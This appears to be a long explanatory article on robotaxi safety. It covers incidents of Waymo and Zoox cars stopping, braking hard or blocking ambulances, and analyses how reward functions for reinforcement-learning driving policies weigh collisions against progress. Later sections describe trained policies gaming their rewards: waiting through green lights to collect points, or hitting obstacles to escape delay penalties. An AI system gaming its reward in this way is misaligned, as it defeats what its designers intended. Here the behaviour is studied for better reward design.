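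Stopping so close to the ramp left arriving drivers very little room. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 34 metres to stop. Anyone who noticed the Waymo only at the end of the ramp would have had to change lanes or hit it. Yet the stationary car would have passed most of the tests described so far, because it was not approaching anything and, under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driver behind must keep a safe distance.

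Understanding AI concludes that almost all the mistakes Waymo's cars made came from being too cautious. A possible exception is a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a primary school at drop-off time. The car had braked from 17 to 6 mph before the impact, and Waymo says a human could not have slowed as quickly. But it was only 40 feet (12 metres) outside a zone with a 15 mph limit, and a more cautious car might already have been going slower.

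Waymo's caution can create risks without making its cars more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the average for human drivers over the same distance, based on about 171 million miles through December 2025. That comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it includes those in which somebody drives into a stopped Waymo.

### Sudden braking

Braking can itself be dangerous. In March 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software after two of its test vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcycles ran into them from behind, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). A motorcyclist following a robotaxi has little protection in a crash and no warning before an unexplained stop.

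Hard braking can also injure the people on board. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. The figure is based on injury records that the technology news site TechCrunch obtained from the American workplace safety regulator in 2026. Eleven of the reports for 2025 came from Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes one driver in Phoenix who was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

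Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises the causes of injury that TechCrunch found. Short, sharp braking caused the most injuries, and often the car was reacting to debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors also described software shutdowns that brought the car to a sudden stop. The records are incomplete because employers have to report only some injuries, and they can't be used to calculate an injury rate without the number of hours driven. Test drivers ride in cars running unfinished software for whole shifts, so passengers probably face a lower risk.

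These injuries show that false alarms can hurt people. Braking for a plastic bag may be the most dangerous moment of the trip for someone in the car or a motorcyclist behind it, yet under a check that compares only the chance of hitting something, the only drawback is lost time.

### Blocked ambulances

A stopped car can also do harm without a crash. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, including cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters. The agency also criticised incidents in which cars drove into active emergency scenes, which is a failure to stop. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency" (Carrier Management, 2026).

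The largest case followed a fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025, which cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymos stalled in traffic lanes or at junctions where the traffic lights were out. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. A single car waiting at a dead traffic light causes a short delay, but one unfamiliar condition can stop hundreds of cars at once if they all run the same software.

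In early March 2026, a Waymo stopped across a road in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Jalopnik's *Waymo Blocks Ambulance From Reaching Mass Shooting* suggests that the delay may have cost lives but offers no evidence. By then Austin had documented 230 issues with self-driving cars, though The Texas Tribune (2026) describes accidents as rare. Counting only crashes would miss nearly all of those issues.

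### More assertive driving

Waymo has changed how its cars drive to reduce the problems caused by caution. SFist (2025) reported in June that the cars had begun to roll forward at crossings before a pedestrian had completely cleared the road. In a December Wall Street Journal article, Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the aim was to make the cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025). He considered this necessary for expanding in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

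Ludwick also argued that traffic rules can conflict. A driver must not cross a double yellow line but must not obstruct traffic either. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, human drivers cross the line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do too. One regular passenger told Bindley that an earlier ride got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now finds that Waymos handle the city centre as well as an Uber driver.

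Other people described the change less favourably. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. A driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel. Police in San Bruno stopped one after an illegal U-turn, and a resident passed on a friend's account of a car rolling through a stop sign, although Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely. In June 2026 a columnist for the Los Angeles Times described a ride in which the car edged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left, annoying the drivers around it.

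These anecdotes don't show whether the new style causes more crashes. Neither do Waymo's published totals, which combine miles from before and after the change. The crashes that Understanding AI reviewed all happened after SFist had noticed the new style, yet most of the cars' apparent mistakes were still stops. That suggests the cars had not started driving more boldly in general. A car can push into a gap at one junction and freeze at the next, since the two responses may come from different parts of its software.

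### Whose risk, and over what period

Even after a collision, staying still is not always safer. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. Staying put would have spared her further injury. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo. The car braked, ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off, although moving would have freed him. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of what happened to Cruise.

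The risk of a stop also depends on how long it lasts. In March 2026, according to a passenger, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area, braked abruptly and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes while other cars swerved round it. Suppose a vehicle arrives every half-minute, or 90 in total, and each has a 1% chance of crashing as it goes round. The chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. If the chance for each vehicle is 0.1%, the total is still about 9%. A planner that looks only five seconds ahead would leave out almost all of this risk, so it would classify stopping as safe at every check.

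Reducing the risk to some road users can therefore increase the risk to others. At the left turn, waiting protects the driverless car and the oncoming driver, but it blocks the traffic behind, and the next gap may be no better. Braking hard for a possible pedestrian shifts some of the risk to the passengers and anyone following. A definition that counts only the car's own collisions over the next few seconds will nearly always favour stopping, and a policy trained on it may learn to keep the car parked. Counting everyone's risk over a longer period would correct that, but it requires much harder predictions. Predicting the danger of the Waymo's stop near the Golden Gate Bridge would have meant allowing for a collision more than two minutes later between two drivers who had not yet come into view.

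## Weighing a collision against progress

To keep a policy from learning to stay parked, reward functions for driving usually give points for progress as well as penalties for collisions. Most designers put the two together in a weighted sum:

R = w_p × progress − w_c × collision + smaller terms, such as comfort and lane keeping

The ratio of the collision weight to the progress weight determines how many kilometres of progress make up for one crash. Designers rarely state this number, but anyone can calculate it from the weights.

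### Reading a crash rate from the weights

Suppose a reward function gives one point per kilometre and takes away C points for a crash. On a 10 km trip, a car that arrives safely scores 10, a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − C, and a car that stays parked scores 0. If a policy completes n trips for every crash, its total per crash is:

10n + 5 − C

Driving and parking are worth the same when this total is zero, which happens when 10n + 5 = C. Because 10n + 5 is the distance in kilometres that the policy covers per crash, the break-even rate, called the indifference point, is one crash per C kilometres. With a penalty of 100, a policy that crashes every 100 km scores the same as a parked car, and one that crashes every 101 km scores better.

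Knox and colleagues give a general version. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the indifference point is the value of p for which

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total score of a trip. If crashes happen halfway through trips of length L, the distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + ½) × L. In the example, p is (C − 5)/(C + 5), so the distance per crash is again C kilometres.

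The indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, because a learner still gains by avoiding crashes when it gives up little reward to do so. But the same weights determine each smaller choice between safety and time. Suppose the reward function subtracts 0.1 points per second of delay, so waiting 20 seconds for the next gap at the left turn loses 2 points. In the earlier calculation, turning after one sighting of the oncoming car slowing carried a 3.3% risk of a crash. With C at 100, that risk is an expected loss of 3.3 points, so the car waits. After a second sighting, the risk is 0.6% and the expected loss is 0.6 points, so the car turns. With C at 10,000, even the 0.1% risk after a third sighting is an expected loss of 10 points, so the car still waits.

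### Tests of published reward functions

In 2021 Knox and colleagues used this arithmetic to check reward functions from driving research. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten, but not for the tenth, in which a collision appeared to be impossible.

Their first test compares a trip that goes well until a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. They presume anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher. One of the seven, published with the CARLA simulator, gives a point per metre. A crash halfway along a 1 km route scores 501, and parking scores 0. Another, for driving round a roundabout, gives 5 points every tenth of a second at the best speed and takes away 10 for a collision,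 so a fifth of a second at that speed makes up for the penalty.

The other two reward functions pass this test, and for them the second test calculates the indifference point:

| | Crossing a junction | Driving through a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a completed trip | 0.8 | −31 |
| Score for standing still until time runs out | −1 | −120 |
| Score for a crash halfway | −10.1 | −2,342 |
| Share of trips that crash at the indifference point | 1 in 6 | 1 in 26 |
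| Distance per crash at the indifference point | 0.11 km | 1.02 km |

(For the crash in the crowd, the appendix prints −516, but the published indifference point matches −2,342, which is also what the reward formula gives.)

At the junction, the car gains 1 point for crossing, loses 10 for a crash and loses 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. It loses 1 point if it stands still for the full 20 seconds, so trying to cross scores better than waiting unless more than one attempt in six ends in a crash.

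Knox and colleagues compared these figures with the rates of police-reported crashes among American drivers. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. Even under the strictest one, for crowds, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car. That ratio implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. The estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober teenager would drive about 75,000 km per crash. In the one-point-per-kilometre example, C would have to be 75,000 instead of 100 to require driving that safe.

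The comparison is rough because police reports omit many minor scrapes, whereas a simulator can count every contact. One of the nine reward functions was also for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road standards. But unreported crashes would have to outnumber reported ones by about 2,000 to one to close the gap.

The penalties are probably so low because nobody chose them to reflect how much risk is acceptable. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money instead. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 and deaths are the only cost, driving is no better or worse than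 staying parked when there is one death per 11.6 million kilometres. A full version would also need prices for injuries, delay, discomfort and breaking the law. In the 2023 journal version of the article, Knox and colleagues judged that all ten reward functions left out at least one outcome that matters.

Progress is also hard to score. If points depend on the share of the route covered, a service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second service.

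### Later reward functions

Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed reward functions and found that most still simply added up their terms, which gives safety no priority over progress. Others used weights that their designers had tuned by hand. The reviewers also point out that the best weights may differ between manoeuvres.

Individual formulas from recent years have similar indifference points. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), on driving in simulated towns unseen in training, gives 50 points per unit of progress and 200 for reaching the goal, and subtracts 500 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, 10 metres of driving offset a crash. If the unit is the whole route, a completed trip earns 250 points and a crash halfway loses a net 475. Ignoring the smaller terms, driving would then score higher on average than staying parked, which scores zero, even if one trip in three ended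 in such a crash.

*CaRL* (2025) uses a simpler reward: the share of the route covered at each step, reduced by penalty factors, minus 1 for a collision. If the full route is worth one point, a crash halfway scores −0.5, so a policy that crashes halfway on two trips in three and finishes the third averages zero, the same as staying parked. However, a collision ends the trip and forfeits the rest of the route, so a policy that can finish safely has good reason to. The low penalty matters most when the car must risk a collision to make progress.

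A formula in *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has no indifference point, because no crash rate, however high, would make parking score better than driving. Its collision penalty is 20 points or half the points earned so far on that trip, whichever is less, so a car that crashes as it sets off loses nothing, and one that crashes later keeps at least half its points.

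### When the penalty is realistic

A low penalty is useful in training because a high one can teach the policy to stay parked. In the one-point-per-kilometre example, driving scores better than parking only if the policy covers more than C kilometres per crash. An untrained policy might crash every 500 metres. With C at 75,000, it would then earn 1 point and lose 150,000 for each kilometre driven. It would soon learn to stand still, and would then collect no driving experience from which to improve.

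Knox and colleagues discuss this as an objection to their own test. They note that the learner has correctly evaluated its present policy as too dangerous to use. However, it may never find a better one.

One remedy is to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, such as one trained to imitate human drivers. Another is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it as the policy improves. By the rule above, a policy that drives 10 km per crash will keep driving only if the penalty is below 10, and one that drives 1,000 km per crash only if it is below 1,000. The designer has to choose the final value in advance and raise the penalty all the way to it. If the policy still crashes too often at that point, leaving the car parked will correctly score higher than driving.

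A realistic penalty also makes the score unreliable from one batch of training to the next. At one crash per 75,000 km, about seven in eight batches of 10,000 km contain no crash, and each of the rest loses at least 75,000 points. This is one reason designers also penalise near misses and getting too close to other road users.

### The blocked road

Penalizing delay is a common way to get a car moving, but it can make a crash the best-scoring option. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose route is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait until the obstacle moved, but a trained policy may drive into it because the penalties for waiting add up while the penalty for a collision stays the same.

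If a reward subtracts w points per second of waiting and C points for a crash, crashing scores better than waiting more than C/w seconds. The roundabout reward in Knox and colleagues' survey subtracts 1 point per second and 10 for a collision, so crashing scores better than waiting more than ten seconds. Waiting for the full 50 seconds of a trip would lose 50 points.

Abouelazm and colleagues argue that changing the weights may ease the problem but won't fully solve it. In practice, a realistic collision penalty would ease it considerably. With C at 75,000 and the waiting penalty unchanged, the road would have to stay blocked for about 21 hours before hitting the obstacle scored better than waiting.

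The reward function is only part of the problem. These simulators end the trip after a collision, which stops the penalty for delay, whereas a crash on a real road makes the delay longer. If the simulator kept applying the penalty after a crash until the road was clear, the car could not reduce it by hitting the obstacle.

Discounting also limits the total penalty for waiting. Many learning systems multiply each later reward by a further factor γ, slightly below 1, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*. A penalty of w per decision can then never add up to more than w/(1 − γ). The roundabout system makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, loses 0.4 points each time it waits and uses a γ of 0.99, so even an endless wait loses at most 40 points. A collision penalty above 40 would remove the reason to hit the obstacle.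 But discounting also shrinks the penalty for future crashes, and a crash 30 seconds away counts for less than half as much as an immediate one.

Some designers don't penalise waiting. *CaRL* ends a trip without a penalty if the car has hardly moved for 90 seconds, and Abouelazm and colleagues don't penalise running out of time, since a car may need to wait for others at a junction. Their simulated cars did not exploit this by standing still. With a reward for progress, traffic rules, driving style and comfort, at most 1% of test trips ran out of time, while 36% to 63% ended in a collision, depending on how dense the traffic was. The lack of a penalty for waiting was not enough to make the cars wait when they should, but adding a penalty for risky situations reduced the collisions.

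### Scores that multiply or drop to zero

Benchmarks for comparing driving systems often multiply progress by a collision penalty instead of adding the two. A typical score in CARLA is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor below 1 for each offence. Suppose the factor for hitting a vehicle is 0.6. A car that finishes the route after one such collision scores 0.6. A cautious car that covers 55% of the route without a collision before time runs out scores 0.55, and a parked car scores 0. With multiplication, a crash takes more off the score the further a car gets, but it can never push the score below that of a parked car. This matters little when comparing systems that all drive, but it means the score can't show whether any of them is safe enough to drive at all.

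The nuPlan benchmark is stricter. Its score combines progress, comfort and minimum time to collision, but drops to zero if the car causes a collision, according to *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A trip with such a collision therefore can't score higher than staying parked. But averaging over many trips lets progress offset collisions again. Suppose a slow, careful policy scores 0.8 on every trip, and a faster one scores 0.9 except when it causes a collision. The faster policy has the higher average as long as it causes a collision on fewer than one trip in nine. Because each score is between 0 and 1, even the most serious crash can't cancel out more than one good trip.

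Dropping progress from the score is no better. Luo and colleagues cite a Waymo challenge for simulated road users in which a policy that never moves has a collision rate of zero but isn't safe.

### Ranking the rules

Ranking the rules by priority removes the need to set an exchange rate between collisions and progress. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. The rule on speeding might count the seconds that the car spends above the limit. The rule on harming people might measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies, so braking would still improve the score when the car can't avoid hitting someone.

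A rulebook ranks such rules by priority. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares two plans on the highest rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs. On the blocked road, a rule against collisions ranks above any rule about delay, so the car waits for as long as the road is blocked.

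The order of the lower rules matters too. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. If keeping in lane ranks above keeping clear of obstacles, the car stays in its lane and passes close to the vehicle. If keeping clear ranks higher, the car crosses the line to leave more room. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, which lets each manufacturer choose between them.

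A strict ranking can have harsh results. In another experiment, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It can brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it can't avoid a collision. When all collisions count equally, its planning software steers it into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more time to slow down. When collisions that are the car's own fault rank higher, the car stays in its lane and collides at a higher speed. Under this ranking, the software would make the same choice however small the difference in fault and however large the difference in speed.

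nuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom, and argued that public debate and regulation, not engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) likewise treats "reach the goal" as one rule among others, alongside keeping clear of pedestrians.

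### Risk is never zero

A strict ranking works in these experiments because many plans tie on the top rule. The planner considers what will happen on each path, and several paths involve no collision. These all score exactly zero for harm, so the planner uses the lower-ranked rules, lane keeping and path length, to choose among them.

When other road users' behaviour is uncertain, the top rule has to use the probability of a collision. A planner that puts risk strictly first then considers progress only when two plans have exactly the same risk, and estimated probabilities almost never match exactly. Suppose that waiting at the line carries a one in ten million chance of a crash, because someone might run into the car from behind, and turning across an almost empty road carries a two in ten million chance. The planner will wait, even if it has already waited for an hour. It would also have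 stayed in the garage rather than start the trip, because that is safer still.

The designer could restore the ties by planning for a single predicted future, in which each plan either leads to a collision or doesn't. But then the chance that the oncoming driver speeds up has no effect unless it is the most likely outcome. The alternative is to set a tolerated level τ and treat any smaller risk as zero:

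violation = max(0, risk − τ)

In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues describe a learning system that ranks lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort, with a threshold for each. They criticise the thresholds because engineers have to tune them by hand, and recommend rulebooks as an alternative that needs none. A rulebook needs no threshold for a rule that a car can obey completely, such as not crossing a solid line, but it does need one for risk.

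Setting the tolerated level τ still means choosing a number, which the ranking seemed to avoid. If τ is one in a million per junction and the car passes five junctions per kilometre, the rule allows up to one crash every 200,000 km at junctions. If τ is one in 100,000, it allows one every 20,000 km. The ranking still differs from a weighted sum, both above and below τ. No time saving can justify a plan with a risk above τ if a safer one is available, but all plans below τ count as equally safe, so the car would accept a risk of 0.9 in a million over a risk of zero to save one second.

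In their own reward function, Abouelazm and colleagues turned the ranking back into weights of 1 for progress, 0.25 for driving style and 0.0625 for comfort. They moved progress up from its usual place at the bottom of a rulebook because a learner that gets very little reward for progress may end up never moving. However, the levels are no longer strictly ranked, since a loss of comfort more than 16 times as large as a gain in progress outweighs that gain.

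### Limits on expected harm

Constrained learning makes the tolerated level part of the training problem. The learner has to

maximise J_progress, subject to J_harm ≤ d

where J_harm is the average harm per trip, for example the expected number of crashes, and d is the limit. If trips are 10 km long, a limit of one crash per 75,000 km means that d is one crash in 7,500 trips.

A common way to solve this is to maximise J_progress − λ × J_harm and adjust λ during training. λ rises while the policy crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often. λ therefore serves as the collision penalty C, but training finds its value from the crash rate the designer chooses. An authority can compare that crash rate with the record of human drivers, which would be hard to do with a penalty of 500 points. Starting with a small λ also gives an untrained policy a chance to move,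 much as Knox and colleagues suggest. A parked car always meets the limit but makes no progress, so any policy that moves and stays within the limit scores better.

The limit applies to the average over the training drives. It holds on the road only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. A policy will also break it many times while it learns. If the limit counts crashes regardless of severity, a policy can meet it by having fewer scrapes but a larger number of serious collisions.

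A policy can also meet an average limit while regularly driving dangerously in some situations. It meets the limit of one crash in 7,500 trips if 99 trips in 100 carry no risk and the remaining one carries a risk of one in 75. The risky trips might be those with an unprotected left turn across fast traffic. Separate limits for left turns, pedestrian crossings and motorway merges would prevent this, but someone would have to choose each limit and estimate from far fewer crashes whether the policy met it.

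## Extra rewards for avoiding risk

A collision penalty gives a learning system no information until a collision happens. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 50 in the five seconds before a crash, and a single penalty doesn't show which one was the mistake. The system can work that out only by comparing many drives that crashed with many that didn't. As its driving improves, crashes become rarer and the comparison takes longer. Designers therefore add auxiliary rewards, which are extra points or penalties for how the car drives during the trip. Researchers call this reward shaping.

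An early experiment shows how such rewards can change driving. In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights, where an obstacle hid part of the crossing traffic. Twice a second, the car chose between stopping, driving at 1 metre per second and driving at 5. One policy gained 1 point for getting across and lost 2 for a collision. The other received a risk score at every step, which assumed that other vehicles would accelerate as hard as they could. It lost nothing if the car could still stop in time or could clear the crossing point at least three seconds before anyone else arrived. Otherwise, it lost up to 1 point, with larger losses for smaller margins.

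Both policies learned to cross successfully most of the time, but the one trained only on outcomes improved less steadily. Where the view was poor, it tended to drive fast and then stop suddenly, while the policy with the risk score slowed to 1 metre per second. The policy with the risk score also did better in most of the harder tests, which had denser traffic, worse obstructions, noisy speed measurements or a shorter field of view.

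The risk score also has an implicit threshold. Its weights are 0.8 for risk and 0.2 for speed, so a car at full speed gains 0.2 points per step, and the risk term cancels that gain when it reaches 0.25. Once the car can no longer stop short, a risk term of 0.25 corresponds to a worst-case gap of 1.55 seconds. A designer who wanted a threshold of 2.5 seconds would have to change the weights or the formula.

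### Common terms and how they mislead

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. The most common reward terms were collisions, speed and distance from the centre of the lane. Designers also use:

- distance to the nearest vehicle or obstacle
- time to collision (TTC), or headway to the vehicle in front
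- penalties for changing lanes
- penalties for sharp steering and sudden changes in acceleration

In their 2021 survey, Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 publications clearly used reward shaping and that two more arguably did. They examined eight of the 13 closely. None of the eight separated the extra rewards from the outcomes the designers wanted, and only two acknowledged using shaping. If a policy trained this way crashes often, a reader can't tell whether it learned badly or correctly maximised a flawed reward.

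Most of these terms describe what careful driving usually looks like, so each can reward the wrong action in an unusual situation. For example, suppose a lane change loses 0.25 points, a crash loses 10, and a driver in the next lane is weaving. Moving one lane further away would cut the risk of a crash from 3% to 1%. That saves 0.2 points on average but loses 0.25, so the car stays beside the weaving driver. One reward function in the survey subtracts 0.25 for a lane change but adds 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle. A lane change can therefore gain points if it helps the car overtake, but it earns no bonus for moving the car away from danger.

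A reward for distance can fail in a similar way. Another function in the survey adds 0.1 points for each metre of sideways distance from the closest vehicle, but doesn't count pedestrians. On a narrow street, a car with an oncoming vehicle on one side and a pedestrian on the other gains points by moving towards the pedestrian.

A third reward function penalises a car for hesitating at a stop sign when it has right of way. That is reasonable if the other drivers wait their turn, but if one sets off early, the penalty still encourages the car to go.

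Knox and colleagues distinguish such terms from real costs. Fuel costs money, so using a little more of it to arrive sooner is a genuine trade-off, and a correctly weighted fuel cost would hardly affect how often the car crashes. Staying close to the lane centre has no value of its own. In a milder example that Knox and colleagues quote, Jaritz and colleagues found that their cars in a racing game didn't take the best line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

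### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the learner applies to later rewards. Moving to a better state gains points and moving back loses them. Over a whole trip, the intermediate potentials cancel out. If every final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same whatever the car does in between, so the policies that were best without the extra rewards are still best with them.

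For example, let Φ be −5 whenever the car is less than a second behind another vehicle and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The car loses 5 points as soon as it gets that close, so the learner gets feedback before any crash. The car regains the 5 points when it drops back. It cannot collect points by repeating this, because the gains and losses cancel.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed only to leave the best policies unchanged. It may not speed up learning, and a poorly chosen potential can slow learning down. It also preserves any fault in the original reward. If that reward ranks driving above staying parked even when driving causes one crash per kilometre, the shaped reward does too.

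Most driving penalties don't have this form because they never give the points back. A typical penalty subtracts points for every second the car follows too closely. With the potential, a car that follows too closely for a minute and then drops back ends with the same score as one that kept its distance. Even if it crashes, it gets the 5 points back when the trip ends and loses only what the original reward deducts for the crash. A designer who thinks tailgating is bad in itself, because it frightens people or breaks the law, would not want that. A permanent penalty may be right in that case, but it changes the definition of good driving, and the designer has to defend that change. Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the score for each.

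A designer can also use an ordinary penalty early in training and gradually reduce it to zero. The final stage of training then uses only the true reward, though the policy may keep habits it learned under the penalty.

### A risk penalty built on safe distances

The 2025 reward function from Abouelazm and colleagues includes a permanent risk penalty, partly based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It surrounds each vehicle or obstacle with an elliptical field in which the penalty rises as the car gets closer. In simplified notation:

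penalty = 1 / [1 + (x/r_x)^m + (y/r_y)^n]⁴

Here x and y are the lengthwise and sideways gaps between the two vehicles, and r_x and r_y are the desired gaps. The exponents m and n are 2 or 4, depending on whether the vehicles are travelling in the same direction, approaching each other or crossing. For a car directly behind another, the penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired gap and 0.06 at the full gap.

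The penalty combines two such fields with equal weight. One has fixed desired gaps of 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre sideways. The other has gaps that grow with speed, based on an adapted RSS formula. With the values in the paper, a car following another at 4 metres per second should keep 4.7 metres away, and a car approaching a stationary obstacle at that speed should keep 5.7 metres away. If several vehicles are nearby, the penalty counts only the riskiest.

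For crossing vehicles, a worst-case time to collision (TTC) replaces the second field. This is the TTC if both vehicles accelerated towards each other as hard as they could. The penalty is zero at 7 seconds or more, about 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less.

The risk penalty needs 15 numbers, including six limits on acceleration and braking, a response time of 0.3 seconds and the 7-second threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues set them by hand, staying close to values used with RSS. The reward therefore depends on a choice of numbers that regulators and manufacturers have not settled for RSS.

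They tested the penalty in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. The car learned from camera and lidar data at seven junctions, with a top speed of 6 metres per second (22 km/h), and drove through three others in the test. One policy trained with their other rewards alone, and another with the risk penalty added:

| Traffic density | Collisions without the penalty | Collisions with it | Off-road without the penalty | Off-road with it |
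|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the maximum | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Three quarters | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

The paper reports that collisions fell by 21% on average, which matches the average fall in percentage points in this table. As a share of the original collisions, the fall was between 38% and 45%. The car's average speed hardly changed, so the fall wasn't due to the car driving very slowly.

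However, for every 100 fewer collisions, about 45 more trips ended with the car leaving the road. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this as a necessary trade-off between keeping safe distances and completing the task. One would also expect it from a reward for moving away from vehicles, as in the example of the pedestrian on the narrow street. The penalty for leaving the road was already 50 points, at least as large as for any collision. The share of successful trips still rose by 9 to 15 percentage points.

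The experiment is good evidence that the penalty helped this learner, but weaker evidence about RSS, because many of the dangerous encounters at a junction are with crossing vehicles, for which the penalty uses TTC. The comparison was also with reduced versions of the same reward function, so it doesn't show how the penalty would compare with other published designs. The policy is still far from usable, since it crashes on one trip in five at 22 km/h.

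### Points for waiting at a green light

*CaRL* takes the opposite approach and removes most of the extra rewards. It compares its reward with that of Roach, a 2021 system for driving in CARLA. Roach adds up points for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules calculate at every step.

At a red light, the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns points until the light changes. In CARLA, lights are red for much longer than they are green. Some policies trained with Roach's reward learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Suppose the light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10, and the car earns a point for each second at the desired speed. Waiting through the whole cycle earns 30 of the 40 available points with no chance of a crash. Good driving could earn all 40, but a policy that still drives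 badly would probably crash and earn nothing more.

Many of the policies eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up to 5 after it, presumably because arriving later gave it a better chance of a red. Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive, because waiting in the same state would bring no lasting gain, however long the light stayed red.

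*CaRL*'s reward gives points only for covering the route and multiplies them by penalty factors. For example, speeding reduces the points gradually, and driving on the pavement cuts them to zero. Running a red light or colliding loses 1 point and ends the trip. The whole route is worth 100 points, so missing the rest of it usually matters far more than losing that 1 point. A stationary car scores zero, however safe and comfortable it is, because the factors multiply progress.

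Two of the factors in the reward are familiar auxiliary terms, so it doesn't depend on route completion alone. One reduces the points as the car moves away from the lane centre. The other halves them if a constant-speed forecast predicts a collision within one second, and in CARLA the halving lasts for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. This is a harsh penalty for a near miss, but the car can't earn anything by stopping to avoid it.

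### What happened with more data

The two rewards responded in opposite ways to larger training batches. A batch is the set of recorded driving moments that the learner averages over each time it adjusts the policy. *CaRL* reports CARLA's driving score on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's added terms | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion with penalty factors | 21 | 38 |

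Each figure is an average over five training runs. With the larger batches, the policies trained on Roach's reward got stuck standing still on many routes, because a stationary car scores well for position and direction. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. *CaRL* hypothesises that averaging over more data removes random variation that would otherwise move the learner out of such behaviour.

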